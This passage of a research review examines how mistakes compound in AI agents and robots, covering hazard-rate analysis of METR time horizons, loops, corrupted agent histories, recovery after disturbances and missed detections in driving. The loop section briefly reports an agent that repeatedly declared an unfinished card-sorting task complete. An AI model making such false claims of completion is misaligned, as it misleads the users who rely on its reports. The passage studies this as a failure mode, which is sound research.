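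In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts, from step 100 on, to the true value plus 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high after 16 to 20 more steps. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, typically after one step.

Each addition of 1 was correct, so there would be no new mistakes here under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues. An annotator who compared each count with the true count would see a burst of errors that never ended. So when errors tend to follow errors, the model may have become less reliable, or it may only be applying a reliable procedure to a wrong number. In the second case, correcting that number would also fix everything that follows from it.

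Bursts can also begin without an earlier mistake. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs on each of two computers. On one of them, 63% of all lines had a wrong count, even though the model had counted perfectly without the extra text.

Serval also found that a different error, misjudging whether the model has already seen a record, became more common late in the run. To exclude self-conditioning, Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. The error rate still rose after step 200, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one computer, and by a similar amount on the other. The counts are very small, but earlier mistakes can't explain this rise. The experiments cover one small family of models and one artificial task, and the results may differ for calculations harder than adding 1.

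### Mistakes in the history and in the world

In the running-total task, a mistake exists only in the conversation. An agent's mistake often also changes something outside the conversation, such as a database entry, and editing the conversation doesn't undo that change. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied the mistake in the conversation and the change outside it separately in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

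One experiment used 319 saved situations in which an agent filling in a planning grid had entered a wrong value. In each, a new model took over from that point. Its score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries, usually three, that were right at the end.

The score was 50% with the history unaltered. Pakhomov and colleagues then changed the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, and the score fell to 44%. When they instead kept the mistake visible and added a truthful note with the correct value, the score rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

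If seeing an earlier mistake were the main cause of further ones, hiding it should have helped. In this setting, though, the record of the mistake was also a clue that the grid needed repair. The gain from the truthful note is weaker evidence, because the note supplied an answer and about three quarters of the gain came from the entry it named. The loss from the false history is harder to explain, because most of it came from entries that the altered record didn't mention. Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for that part.

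In a second experiment, which used simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both whether a change to a database had taken effect and whether the agent's history reported it as a success or a failure. Reporting success rather than failure raised the task completion rate from 38% to 49% when the change had taken effect, but lowered it from 45% to 28% when it had not.

Restarting with an empty context removes the history without falsifying it, but the task may be just as hard the second time. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that a fresh context changed how agents failed but did not raise their success rate, and that it took longer and cost more. Its 20 attempts per condition may have been too few to detect a moderate benefit.

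An earlier mistake may sometimes help an agent recover from a later one. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when both errors were of the same type, and from 47.5% when the types differed. The agents may have reused a repair that had worked. But some types of error are also easier to repair than others, and an agent that has recovered from an easy type once will probably do so again. Planting the first error at random would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for self-conditioning.

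### Repeated-action loops

The most visible kind of burst is a loop, in which an agent keeps repeating an action that doesn't work. When steps are labeled one by one, a loop can appear as a long series of wrong steps. That series alone doesn't show that each failed attempt caused the next.

The failed runs in *ComponentBench*, 55.8% of which ended in such a loop, suggest otherwise. In one task, an agent had to reorder the cards in a column to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, concluded that the cards were already in the right order, and spent all 20 allowed steps declaring the task complete without moving a card. That false belief was enough to produce every later step.

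In another run, an agent had to drag a bar to 42%. The scale was only about 100 pixels wide, and the agent's drags kept missing the target. It made smaller and smaller adjustments until it ran out of steps at about 28%. The obstacle was poor control of the pointer, which was present before the first attempt and persisted throughout the run.

The most common cause of failure in *ComponentBench* was this kind of difficulty setting a continuous value, which accounted for 20.2% of failed runs. In another 19.9%, the agent lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a text selection, before it could use it. The classification treats repetition as the main cause only if a run has no evidence of a more specific one, which was the case in 11.2% of failed runs. A loop is therefore a persistent symptom that can have many causes. Often the agent's actions leave the state almost unchanged, so it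 is stuck in the same way as the robot arm that never left its resting position.

Extra steps seldom help an agent in this position. In the *CodeTracer* experiments, Li, Yao and colleagues raised the limit on coding agents from 40 steps to 150 or more. Across five models, the share of solved tasks rose by at most about four percentage points, and for GPT-5 it didn't rise at all. Agents that had committed early to a wrong explanation of a bug often spent the extra steps on redundant searches and trial-and-error edits.

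In some loops, though, the record of a failed action makes the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each test, Gumaan chose a faulty tool call in advance and compared the model's probability of writing it before and after adding the call and its error message to the context. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

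Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment. The presence of the call's exact wording accounted for 83% of the effect, so misunderstanding the message was not the main reason. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't reduce the effect, but replacing the call's wording with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of it. The copying effect weakened with model size even within the small range Gumaan tested, and current agents run on far larger models.

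Deleting the failed call and retrying made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, with no change in task success. The deletion restored the context that had led to the faulty call, and a model that always chooses its most likely output responds identically to the same context. To break the loop, the context has to change after the failure, and in these small models the change has to be something other than a copy of the failed call.

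## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run

Researchers can test whether mistakes cause further mistakes by measuring how the hazard rate changes during a run. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. If mistakes do cause further mistakes, the rate should rise, because a run that hasn't failed yet may already contain errors. If failures are isolated accidents, the rate should stay constant.

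A falling hazard rate means that the risk of failure is highest early in the run. For example, an agent may misread its instructions or be unable to install the software it needs, but if it gets past these early steps, it is fairly unlikely to fail later. A constant bias tends to produce a rising hazard rate if its effects build up, as in the toy loop where every run failed at step 16.

State-dependent failures can produce any of these shapes, because the risk depends on when the run reaches a failure-prone state. The robot arm that never left its resting position failed at the start of its runs, whereas an agent that loses information as its context grows fails late. A hazard rate that changes during a run is therefore evidence against independent, equally likely slips, but it doesn't identify the cause.

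### Weibull curves and Ord's change of mind

The Weibull curve is the simplest common model in which the hazard rate can change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of getting through a time t without failing, s sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. Doubling the elapsed time multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(k − 1). With k = 1 the hazard rate is constant, which gives Ord's half-life model. It falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The table compares four agents that all succeed on half of one-hour tasks:

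| k | Change in hazard rate when elapsed time doubles | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −35% | 74% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.6 | −24% | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 1 | none | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 2 | +100% | 99% | 6% | almost 0% |

Most of the evidence on agents comes from METR's tasks. These data show whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. Analysts therefore infer the hazard rate from how success falls as tasks get longer, measuring length by how many minutes the task takes a human.

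In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to these data. According to Zhao's summary, k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The analysis changed Ord's mind about the constant hazard rate because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential, which is a special case of it.

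Ord saw little change in the fitted k as models improved, which suggests that progress lowered the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task. People's lower k means that they would do better on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon, and worse on very short ones. Ord was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower k, closer to that of people, would explain this perfectly, but the model's estimated k was similar to that of other agents. Ord suspects noise, because there is little data on any single model.

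The shape of the curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under the half-life model. METR uses a different two-parameter curve, the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

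More data of the same kind would not easily settle this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because a 99% horizon allows only 1% of attempts to fail.

### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

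Success rates across a mix of tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant in every task. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a rate of 1.0 per hour. At the start, the average is 0.55 per hour. After two hours, 82% of the runs on the safer tasks have survived, but only 14% of those on the riskier tasks. The safer tasks now account for 86% of the surviving runs, so the average hazard rate has dropped to about 0.23 per hour.

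The same thing happens when each task has a fixed length. This agent would succeed on 64% of one-hour tasks, 48% of two-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate that gave 48% at two hours would give only 23% at four. An analyst who saw only the success rates might conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

Zhao shows how little the success curve alone can establish. METR's log-logistic curve is

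S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Zhao considers tasks whose hazard rates follow the same Weibull shape but differ by a constant factor, because some tasks are harder than others. Some mixture of such tasks can produce the log-logistic curve for any k that is at least β. If β is 0.8, the hazard rate within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the success curve would be exactly the same. Only a β above 1 would settle the direction, because k would then have to be above 1 too.

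A fitted Weibull curve likewise gives only a lower limit on the k within tasks. When Zhao simulated a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, a single Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the leading-model values that persuaded Ord.

Real tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for agents. For example, METR found that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A mixture of task difficulties could therefore realistically explain the low k values.

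A manager who wants to know how often an agent will complete a typical four-hour task can use the pooled curve, whatever produced it. But someone deciding when to check on a running agent needs to know how the risk changes within the run, which the pooled curve can't show.

### What pairs of runs add

Repeated runs of the same task can help, because each run faces the same difficulty. In the example with two kinds of task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 82% of the time for the safer kind and 14% of the time for the riskier kind. The average, pass^2, is 48%, which is also the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks. The figures match because two one-hour runs expose the agent to two hours of risk in total, and under a constant hazard rate it doesn't matter how those hours are divided.

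If the hazard rate rises during a run, pass^2 on one-hour tasks (the chance that two runs both succeed) is higher than single-run success on two-hour tasks, because neither short run reaches the riskier second hour. If the hazard rate falls, pass^2 is lower, because both short runs go through the riskier first hour.

Zhao uses this comparison to estimate k. For Weibull hazards, pass^2 on tasks of length t equals the single-run success rate on tasks of length 2^(1/k)·t. The factor 2^(1/k) is 1.4 if k = 2, 2 if k = 1, and 4 if k = 0.5. Pass^2 can therefore distinguish the three explanations of the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8. On tasks at the 50% horizon, both runs would succeed 33% of the time with k = 0.8, 36% with k = 1, and 43% with k = 2.

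The method requires that runs of the same task be independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks be the same at every length. The conclusion about k also depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task.

Comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths can make the hazard rate seem to rise during a run when it is actually constant. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a ten-step task and a 2% chance at each step of a 20-step task, perhaps because the longer task comes with longer instructions. The agent completes 90% of the ten-step tasks and 67% of the 20-step tasks. An analyst who assumes that the first ten steps of a 20-step task carry the same risk as a ten-step task would calculate a risk of 1% per step in the first ten steps and 3% in the next ten, and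 would wrongly conclude that the hazard rate triples during the run.

Zhao proves that data on final outcomes can't reveal this error if they are compatible with the prefix assumption. If the chance of success falls with task length, one can always draw a single survival curve through the results and treat each task as the beginning of the next longer one. Final outcomes can contradict the assumption only in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks. To test it properly, researchers need to check whether runs are still correct at a fixed point partway through.

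### The same steps in a short and a long task

Zhao did this with an arithmetic task in which every step had one correct answer. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply its last result by the next number in the first list and add the next number in the second. A 24-step task used the same numbers as the first 24 steps of a 48-step task.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that reasons before it answers, attempted 100 such tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. For 65 of the tasks, it did better on the short version, for 17 it did worse, and for 18 it did equally well.

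New sets of tasks gave the same result. The short version was ahead by 14 percentage points in a repeat with the same settings, by 13 points with the settings recommended for the model, and by about 10 points in a further experiment. With the recommended settings, the gap appeared only near the end of the shorter task. The two versions were level after six steps and two points apart after 18. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% went wrong by step 24 if the task ended there, compared with 13.4% if it continued to step 48.

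A second open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, rarely failed on short tasks, so the effect appeared only on longer ones. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. In 69 of the 800 longer runs, the model gave no answer that the program could read, and Zhao counted these as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct up to step 48, the gap would have been at least 23 points.

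Longer lists were the largest single cause of the drop in accuracy. A 48-step task has longer lists than a 24-step task and also asks for more results. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only 24 results, adding a sentence to explain the request. The longer lists lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, while asking for more results lowered it by only 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 17 points, about half of the total drop, and asking for more results lowered it by another 11.

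The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually look for such problems. They also led the model to write about 40% more text. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model had trouble finding the right number in a longer list or made mistakes because it reasoned at greater length.

Zhao could also use the checks at fixed points to measure the hazard rate within runs of a single length, without the prefix assumption. If the hazard rate never rose, the share of runs still correct at step 48 should be at least as high as pass^2 at step 24. It was about 50 points lower in the first experiment and 13 points lower for gpt-oss-20b. The risk of failure therefore rose during runs on at least some tasks, though not necessarily at every step or on most tasks.

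When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate fell to that of an ordinary 24-step task, so the later steps were not harder in themselves. The restart shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, and either change could explain the improvement. Under either explanation, the failures depend on the state, which includes the context.

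Zhao then estimated k from final outcomes, as analysts must do with METR's data, and compared it with an estimate from checkpoints within the runs. In the first experiment, the pass^2 method gave a k of about 7.4 across tasks but 3.8 within runs. Both values indicate a rising hazard rate, but the across-task estimate overstated the rise because the prefix assumption failed.

These experiments show that the assumption can fail, but not that it fails on METR's tasks. They cover two fairly small models and one kind of arithmetic, without tools or an environment that responds to the model's actions. Also, a software task that takes people eight hours doesn't normally begin with the same steps as one that takes four.

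### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao also applied the pass^2 method to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and partly overlap. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. Zhao says this result does not rule out a fall.

In the standard analysis, the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, appeared to have a rising hazard rate. The 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five such models in the older release and for nine of ten in the newer one. Runs launched together may have shared technical problems, which would make their outcomes agree more often and raise the estimate of k. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. The result held for all five models in the older release, but for only three of the five in the newer release that had enough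 data.

The source of the human task times made a larger difference. METR times skilled people on most tasks but relies on expert estimates or times from quality checks where it has no reliable measurements. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the interval for k no longer lay above 1 for any of the ten strong models in the newer release, though it still did for three of five in the older release.

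Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also fell. Across all the models that Zhao could analyze in the newer release, the median k was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with only timed tasks and 1.0 with only tasks whose times were estimated. Both subsets could give lower values than the full set if agents find tasks with estimated times harder than timed tasks of the same nominal length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that long tasks more often have estimated times. In the full set, success would then fall faster with length partly because the kind of task changes. Zhao lists errors in the human times and a changing mix of tasks as possible explanations, but could not determine which was responsible.

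Random errors in the human times are a less likely explanation, since they would usually make k look too low. Systematic errors could make it look too high. For example, if experts underestimate the longest tasks, success appears to fall off over a shorter range of times than it really does.

Even the results that hold up under these checks can be interpreted in two ways. A k above 1 may mean that the risk of failure rises as an agent works, as it would if errors compounded, or that longer tasks are disproportionately hard from the first step. METR's data fit both interpretations, and the arithmetic experiments show that the second can occur. The reanalysis therefore removes much of the support for a falling hazard rate but does not establish that the rate rises.

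Human minutes may also be a poor unit for measuring how an agent's risk changes during a run. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems, but that difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes. An agent's success rate would then be nearly level over that range and fall beyond it. The hazard rate per human minute would seem close to zero for half an hour and then rise, even if the agent's risk followed no such pattern during a run. No single value of k would describe that curve well.

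### Time horizons in late 2026

Time horizons have grown much longer since Ord proposed the half-life model. In March 2025, the longest was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

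METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. It had warned that the old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon on the old tasks was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts too raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone underestimate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

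Even an agent with a long horizon may be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. With a 27-hour horizon, a constant hazard rate would imply 99% success on tasks of about 23 minutes. If the pooled k were still 0.6, the agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about a minute and a half. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, but that does not determine how long they are.

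### Measuring the hazard at every step

Researchers need neither human minutes nor the prefix assumption if they give all runs the same length and record the step at which each one fails. The hazard rate at a step is then the number of runs that fail there divided by the number that were still going. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, with 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps and eight language models.

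Bogdanov and colleagues adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each step, an agent chose to wait or to eat, and eating ended the run. They also varied the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before choosing.

Agents ate the marshmallow at the first step in 6.2% of runs. About 82% of runs reached the end, which implies an average risk of about 0.7% at each later step. The hazard rate for the pooled runs therefore fell sharply.

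Part of this fall is probably another effect of mixing. Agents told to act as a child had 8.7 times the odds of eating at each step as agents given an adult persona. The most easily tempted agents tend to drop out first, so the remaining runs are safer on average even if no agent becomes more patient. Bogdanov and colleagues adjusted for persona and model in a regression, but they assumed that the risk changed over time in the same way for every model.

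The separate survival curves show that the risk of failure changed differently across models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly constant hazard rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek 3.1 and gpt-oss-20b failed mostly at the start. The hazard rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early in the run and again late in it. A Weibull distribution with a single shape parameter k could not describe those two models, because its hazard rate can only rise, fall or stay constant. Each model's curve combines runs with different personas, so its shape may not match how the risk changes in an individual run.

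The agents' stated reasons for eating also changed over time. They cited impulse or craving in 43% of their explanations in the first six steps, compared with 16% in the last six. Late in the run, they weighed pros and cons in 42% of explanations and mentioned fatigue or boredom in 20%. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the way people write about waiting, and that a long wait makes fatigue a more natural excuse. They don't take the change as evidence that the models tire.

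The experiment is more useful as an example of measuring a hazard rate than as evidence of how working agents fail. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the rules allowed the agent to eat at any time, so an early end was a poor choice rather than a mistake in carrying out a task. The agent's earlier choices also changed little except how long it had waited. A software agent's actions change its files, tools and context, and its risk of failure at step 15 can depend on all of them.

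## Whether a failure ends when its cause is removed

A failure can continue after its cause is gone. When DriveFI corrupted a simulated car's throttle for 30 frames, the car soon undid the effect. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" never recovered, although the cause of its failure was also temporary.

After a fault is removed from the toy loop, the deviation it caused can fade, persist or, past the threshold, grow. Whether a failure ends when its cause is removed therefore depends on the system and on the state the cause leaves it in.

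### Recoverability

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, turn this into a measurable quantity. For a policy π, a state s and a number of remaining steps H, recoverability is

Q(s, H) = Pr(π completes the task from s within H steps, with the disturbance gone)

If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, Q is 0 or 1 for each saved state, and the recovery rate is the share of runs in which Q is 1.

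Whether a system recovers depends on the number of steps left as well as on its state. Suppose a shock of 1 hits the toy loop and the task succeeds once the deviation is below 0.1. With a = 0.9 this takes 22 steps, so the system recovers if it has 30 steps left but not if it has 10. With a = 0.5 it takes only four steps.

Recoverability also depends on the policy. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) tested a policy on a real robot that was competent when undisturbed. After disturbances such as a collision of the arm, the policy succeeded in 21 of 100 attempts. With an added recovery method and no change to the policy, it succeeded in 90, so most of the states in which the policy had failed were recoverable. Continuing with the original plan could make the situation worse. In 21 of the 79 failures, the policy followed its outdated plan until the arm hit something or the operator stopped it.

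### Restoring exact states in a simulator

Wu and colleagues studied OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered part of the camera images in a way that misled the model. When the disturbance was present throughout, its success rate on a set of long simulated tasks fell from 91% to 9%. This drop combines the errors the robot makes while the disturbance is in view with any harm that remains afterwards.

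To isolate the lasting harm, Wu and colleagues saved the simulator's state at several points, removed the disturbance and let the same model continue. The simulator's standard snapshot left out the gripper's internal command, the current camera image and some variables that determine where fixtures stand, so a run resumed from it could diverge from the original even if nobody had changed anything. They added the missing parts and used only snapshots from which a replay reproduced the original actions and outcome exactly.

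The researchers compared the disturbed runs with four kinds of control run. One had no disturbance. Another had a meaningless image of the same size in the same place, to test whether blocking part of the view was enough to cause the harm. In the other two, the camera images were normal, but the researchers added movement errors as large as those the disturbance had caused. In one of these, the errors pointed in a new random direction for each action chunk (a group of eight movements lasting 0.4 seconds), and in the other they pointed in one random direction for the whole run.

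The table shows how many runs on the long tasks recovered. It counts chunks from when the disturbance first clearly affected the robot's actions.

| Chunks after onset | Misleading image | Equal errors, one direction | Equal errors, changing direction | Meaningless image | No disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 100% |
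| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 100% |

All the undisturbed runs succeeded with the same number of steps left, so a lack of time alone can't explain the other results. After five chunks, or two seconds, 36.2% of the misled runs were recoverable, compared with 87.0% and 89.9% for the runs with errors of equal size. The controls therefore rule out the blocked view, the size of the errors and a steady push in one direction as simple explanations. A second set of tasks gave similar results, with 39.3% of misled runs recoverable after five chunks, against 85.4% and 93.3%.

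The two controls with added errors roughly imitate two of the time patterns. Errors in changing directions resemble a series of one-off faults, and errors in one direction resemble a persistent bias that lasts two seconds. The robot recovered from each kind nearly nine times out of ten. The misleading image did far more lasting harm. It caused errors that depended on what the robot saw, which is closer to a state-dependent failure.

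Wu and colleagues did not find out why recoverability fell. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended by using up its steps, so some might have succeeded with more time. On the long tasks, the misled robot touched its surroundings for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 0.5 in undisturbed runs. But contact was negligible in the second set of tasks, where recoverability fell just as far. Consecutive errors in the misled runs pointed in similar directions, but errors in the control with a single direction were even more consistent. The controls leave open the possibility that the misleading image pushed the robot in directions that were especially bad for the task, whereas a random direction often does little harm.

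The experiment tested one type of disturbance in simulation. An older model with the same underlying network also recovered less often after the misleading image than after the meaningless one. The difference was 39 percentage points after five chunks, but that comparison used 33 runs.

### Longer faults and later responses

Mechanical faults can also have effects that continue after the fault is removed. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated robot arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the policy completed the task. They attribute this to the arm moving further and further from any position the policy would reach in normal operation. They did not run controls with other errors of equal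 size, so the trend shows that duration matters but not whether a locked joint does more lasting harm than other faults.

If the harm builds up during the fault, it helps to correct the robot's course before the fault ends. Jo and colleagues trained a small add-on that infers the fault from recent joint movements and adjusts the policy's commands. With a joint locked for the entire run, the add-on raised the average success rate of the policy π0.5 from 48.4% to 55.2%. Success depended heavily on which joint was locked. Without the add-on, π0.5 succeeded in 87% of runs with one joint locked and in none with another, where the add-on could not help.

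Wu and colleagues measured how much a late response lowers the success rate. They trained an adapter, a small addition to the model, to choose good actions despite the misleading image. On the long tasks, 7.7% of runs succeeded without the adapter, 47.4% succeeded when it took over one chunk after onset, and 20.5% succeeded when it took over after five chunks. On the second set of tasks, the same delay of 1.6 seconds lowered success from 88.1% to 39.3%.

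Unlike in the recoverability experiment, the disturbance stayed in view throughout, so these figures measure the benefit of responding quickly, not recovery after the cause is gone. They come from only 26 and 28 starting situations, but two other training methods that used misleading images lost about as much from the delay. At either starting time, the three methods differed from one another by much less than that loss.

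A quick response can also do harm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple remedy for a language-model agent that performs household tasks in text form. At one point in a run, the agent received an outdated observation, or none. The surrounding program could then "refresh" by giving the agent a current description. For each situation, the researchers continued the run twice from the same point, once with the refresh and once without. They tested refreshing immediately and after one, two and four further actions.

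A refresh can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. The average benefit is

benefit = share of runs rescued − share of runs harmed

The value of a refresh varied with the error, the moment and the run. An average benefit of 3% could mean that refreshing rescued 3% of runs and harmed none, or that it rescued 20% and harmed 17%. Because of this variation, Xiao and colleagues trained a program to refresh only when it predicted a benefit. Over 300 test runs, this raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, a net gain of nine runs. Seven of those came from runs in which the agent had seen an observation two actions old. The program did not interfere in any run that had received correct observations.

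### Undoing an agent's mistake

Software agents recovered from their first mistake in only about 30% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues labeled. But a program, unlike a robot arm, can often return to a saved copy of its files. This removes the effect of a mistake only if it restores everything that influences later steps, including the agent's context. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both the agent's environment and its context to the same earlier point. It also gives the agent a short note about what it learned in the meantime, such as an explanation that proved false, so that the agent doesn't repeat the failed attempt.

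After an error, the screen can look right again while something else, such as a setting in a hidden file, is still wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter test for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. The researchers take a successful run, lead the agent astray partway through and let it try to return to the earlier state. They then replay the remaining actions of the successful run, and count the recovery only if the screen matches and these actions still complete the task. Agents rarely tried to return to an earlier state on their own. Giving a model the explicit job of restoring that state raised its success rate more than tenfold.

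A system that returns to an earlier state must also choose how far back to go. Bang and colleagues took failed runs, perfectly restored various earlier points, and let the agent continue from them. Resuming partway through the run succeeded more often than starting over, especially when the agent had few attempts. Even a randomly chosen point worked better than the beginning. But a saved state may already contain an undetected mistake. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) therefore requires the recovery program to support its choice of starting point with evidence before resuming automatically. In tests with files, a program could restore a saved state accurately and finish the task even after resuming from a point the rules did not allow.

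### Missed detections in driving

A self-driving car often loses sight of another vehicle for a moment. The length of this gap largely determines whether its effect ends when the vehicle reappears. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) showed this in simulation with the Apollo 3.5 driving system. The car followed another vehicle along a straight road to a red light, while the researchers randomly hid that vehicle from the car's perception. They varied the average length of the gaps separately from the share of time the car detected the vehicle.

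Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

Two detectors can each miss 10% of 200 frames but affect a system differently. The first misses every tenth frame, and the second misses 20 frames in a row. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides figures for a system that processes ten frames per second. Its tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame, drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. The tracker therefore never drops the car with the first detector, but with the second it drops the car after nine missed frames, leaving the system without a track of the car for the remaining 11 frames, or 1.1 seconds.

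When a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or five frames, can be enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, nine to lose track of the car and five to delay the braking. The total number of misses still doesn't reliably predict a crash, because two separate blocks of nine are harmless even though they add up to 18. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same limits of nine and five.

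The tracker drops a car after nine misses in a row. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, this would happen in about one in 24 million approaches of 55 frames, the longest that Salay and colleagues consider. But misses are independent only if their causes are independent from one frame to the next. Salay and colleagues point out that rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas an awkwardly reflective car will keep causing errors for as long as it is in view.

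A two-state chain, like the one for agents' mistakes, describes this difference. Let p be the chance of losing the object in the next frame while the car can see it, and q the chance of finding it again while the car can't. Then

share of frames missed = p/(p + q), average gap = 1/q frames

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the car misses 10% of frames, in gaps of 1.1 frames on average. With p = 0.011 and q = 0.1, it also misses 10%, but the average gap is ten frames.

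Suppose that the error in the car's estimate of the other vehicle's position starts at 1, grows by 10% in each missed frame and returns to 1 at the next detection. After a gap of n frames, the squared error is 1.21^n. Its average over all gaps is finite only if

1.21·(1 − q) < 1

The left side is 0.12 for q = 0.9 but 1.09 for q = 0.1. When q = 0.1, very long gaps are rare but so harmful that the average is infinite. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) proves a more general result for a standard method of tracking a changing state from noisy measurements. For a given chance of recovery q, the expected error stays bounded only if the chance of failure p is below a critical value.

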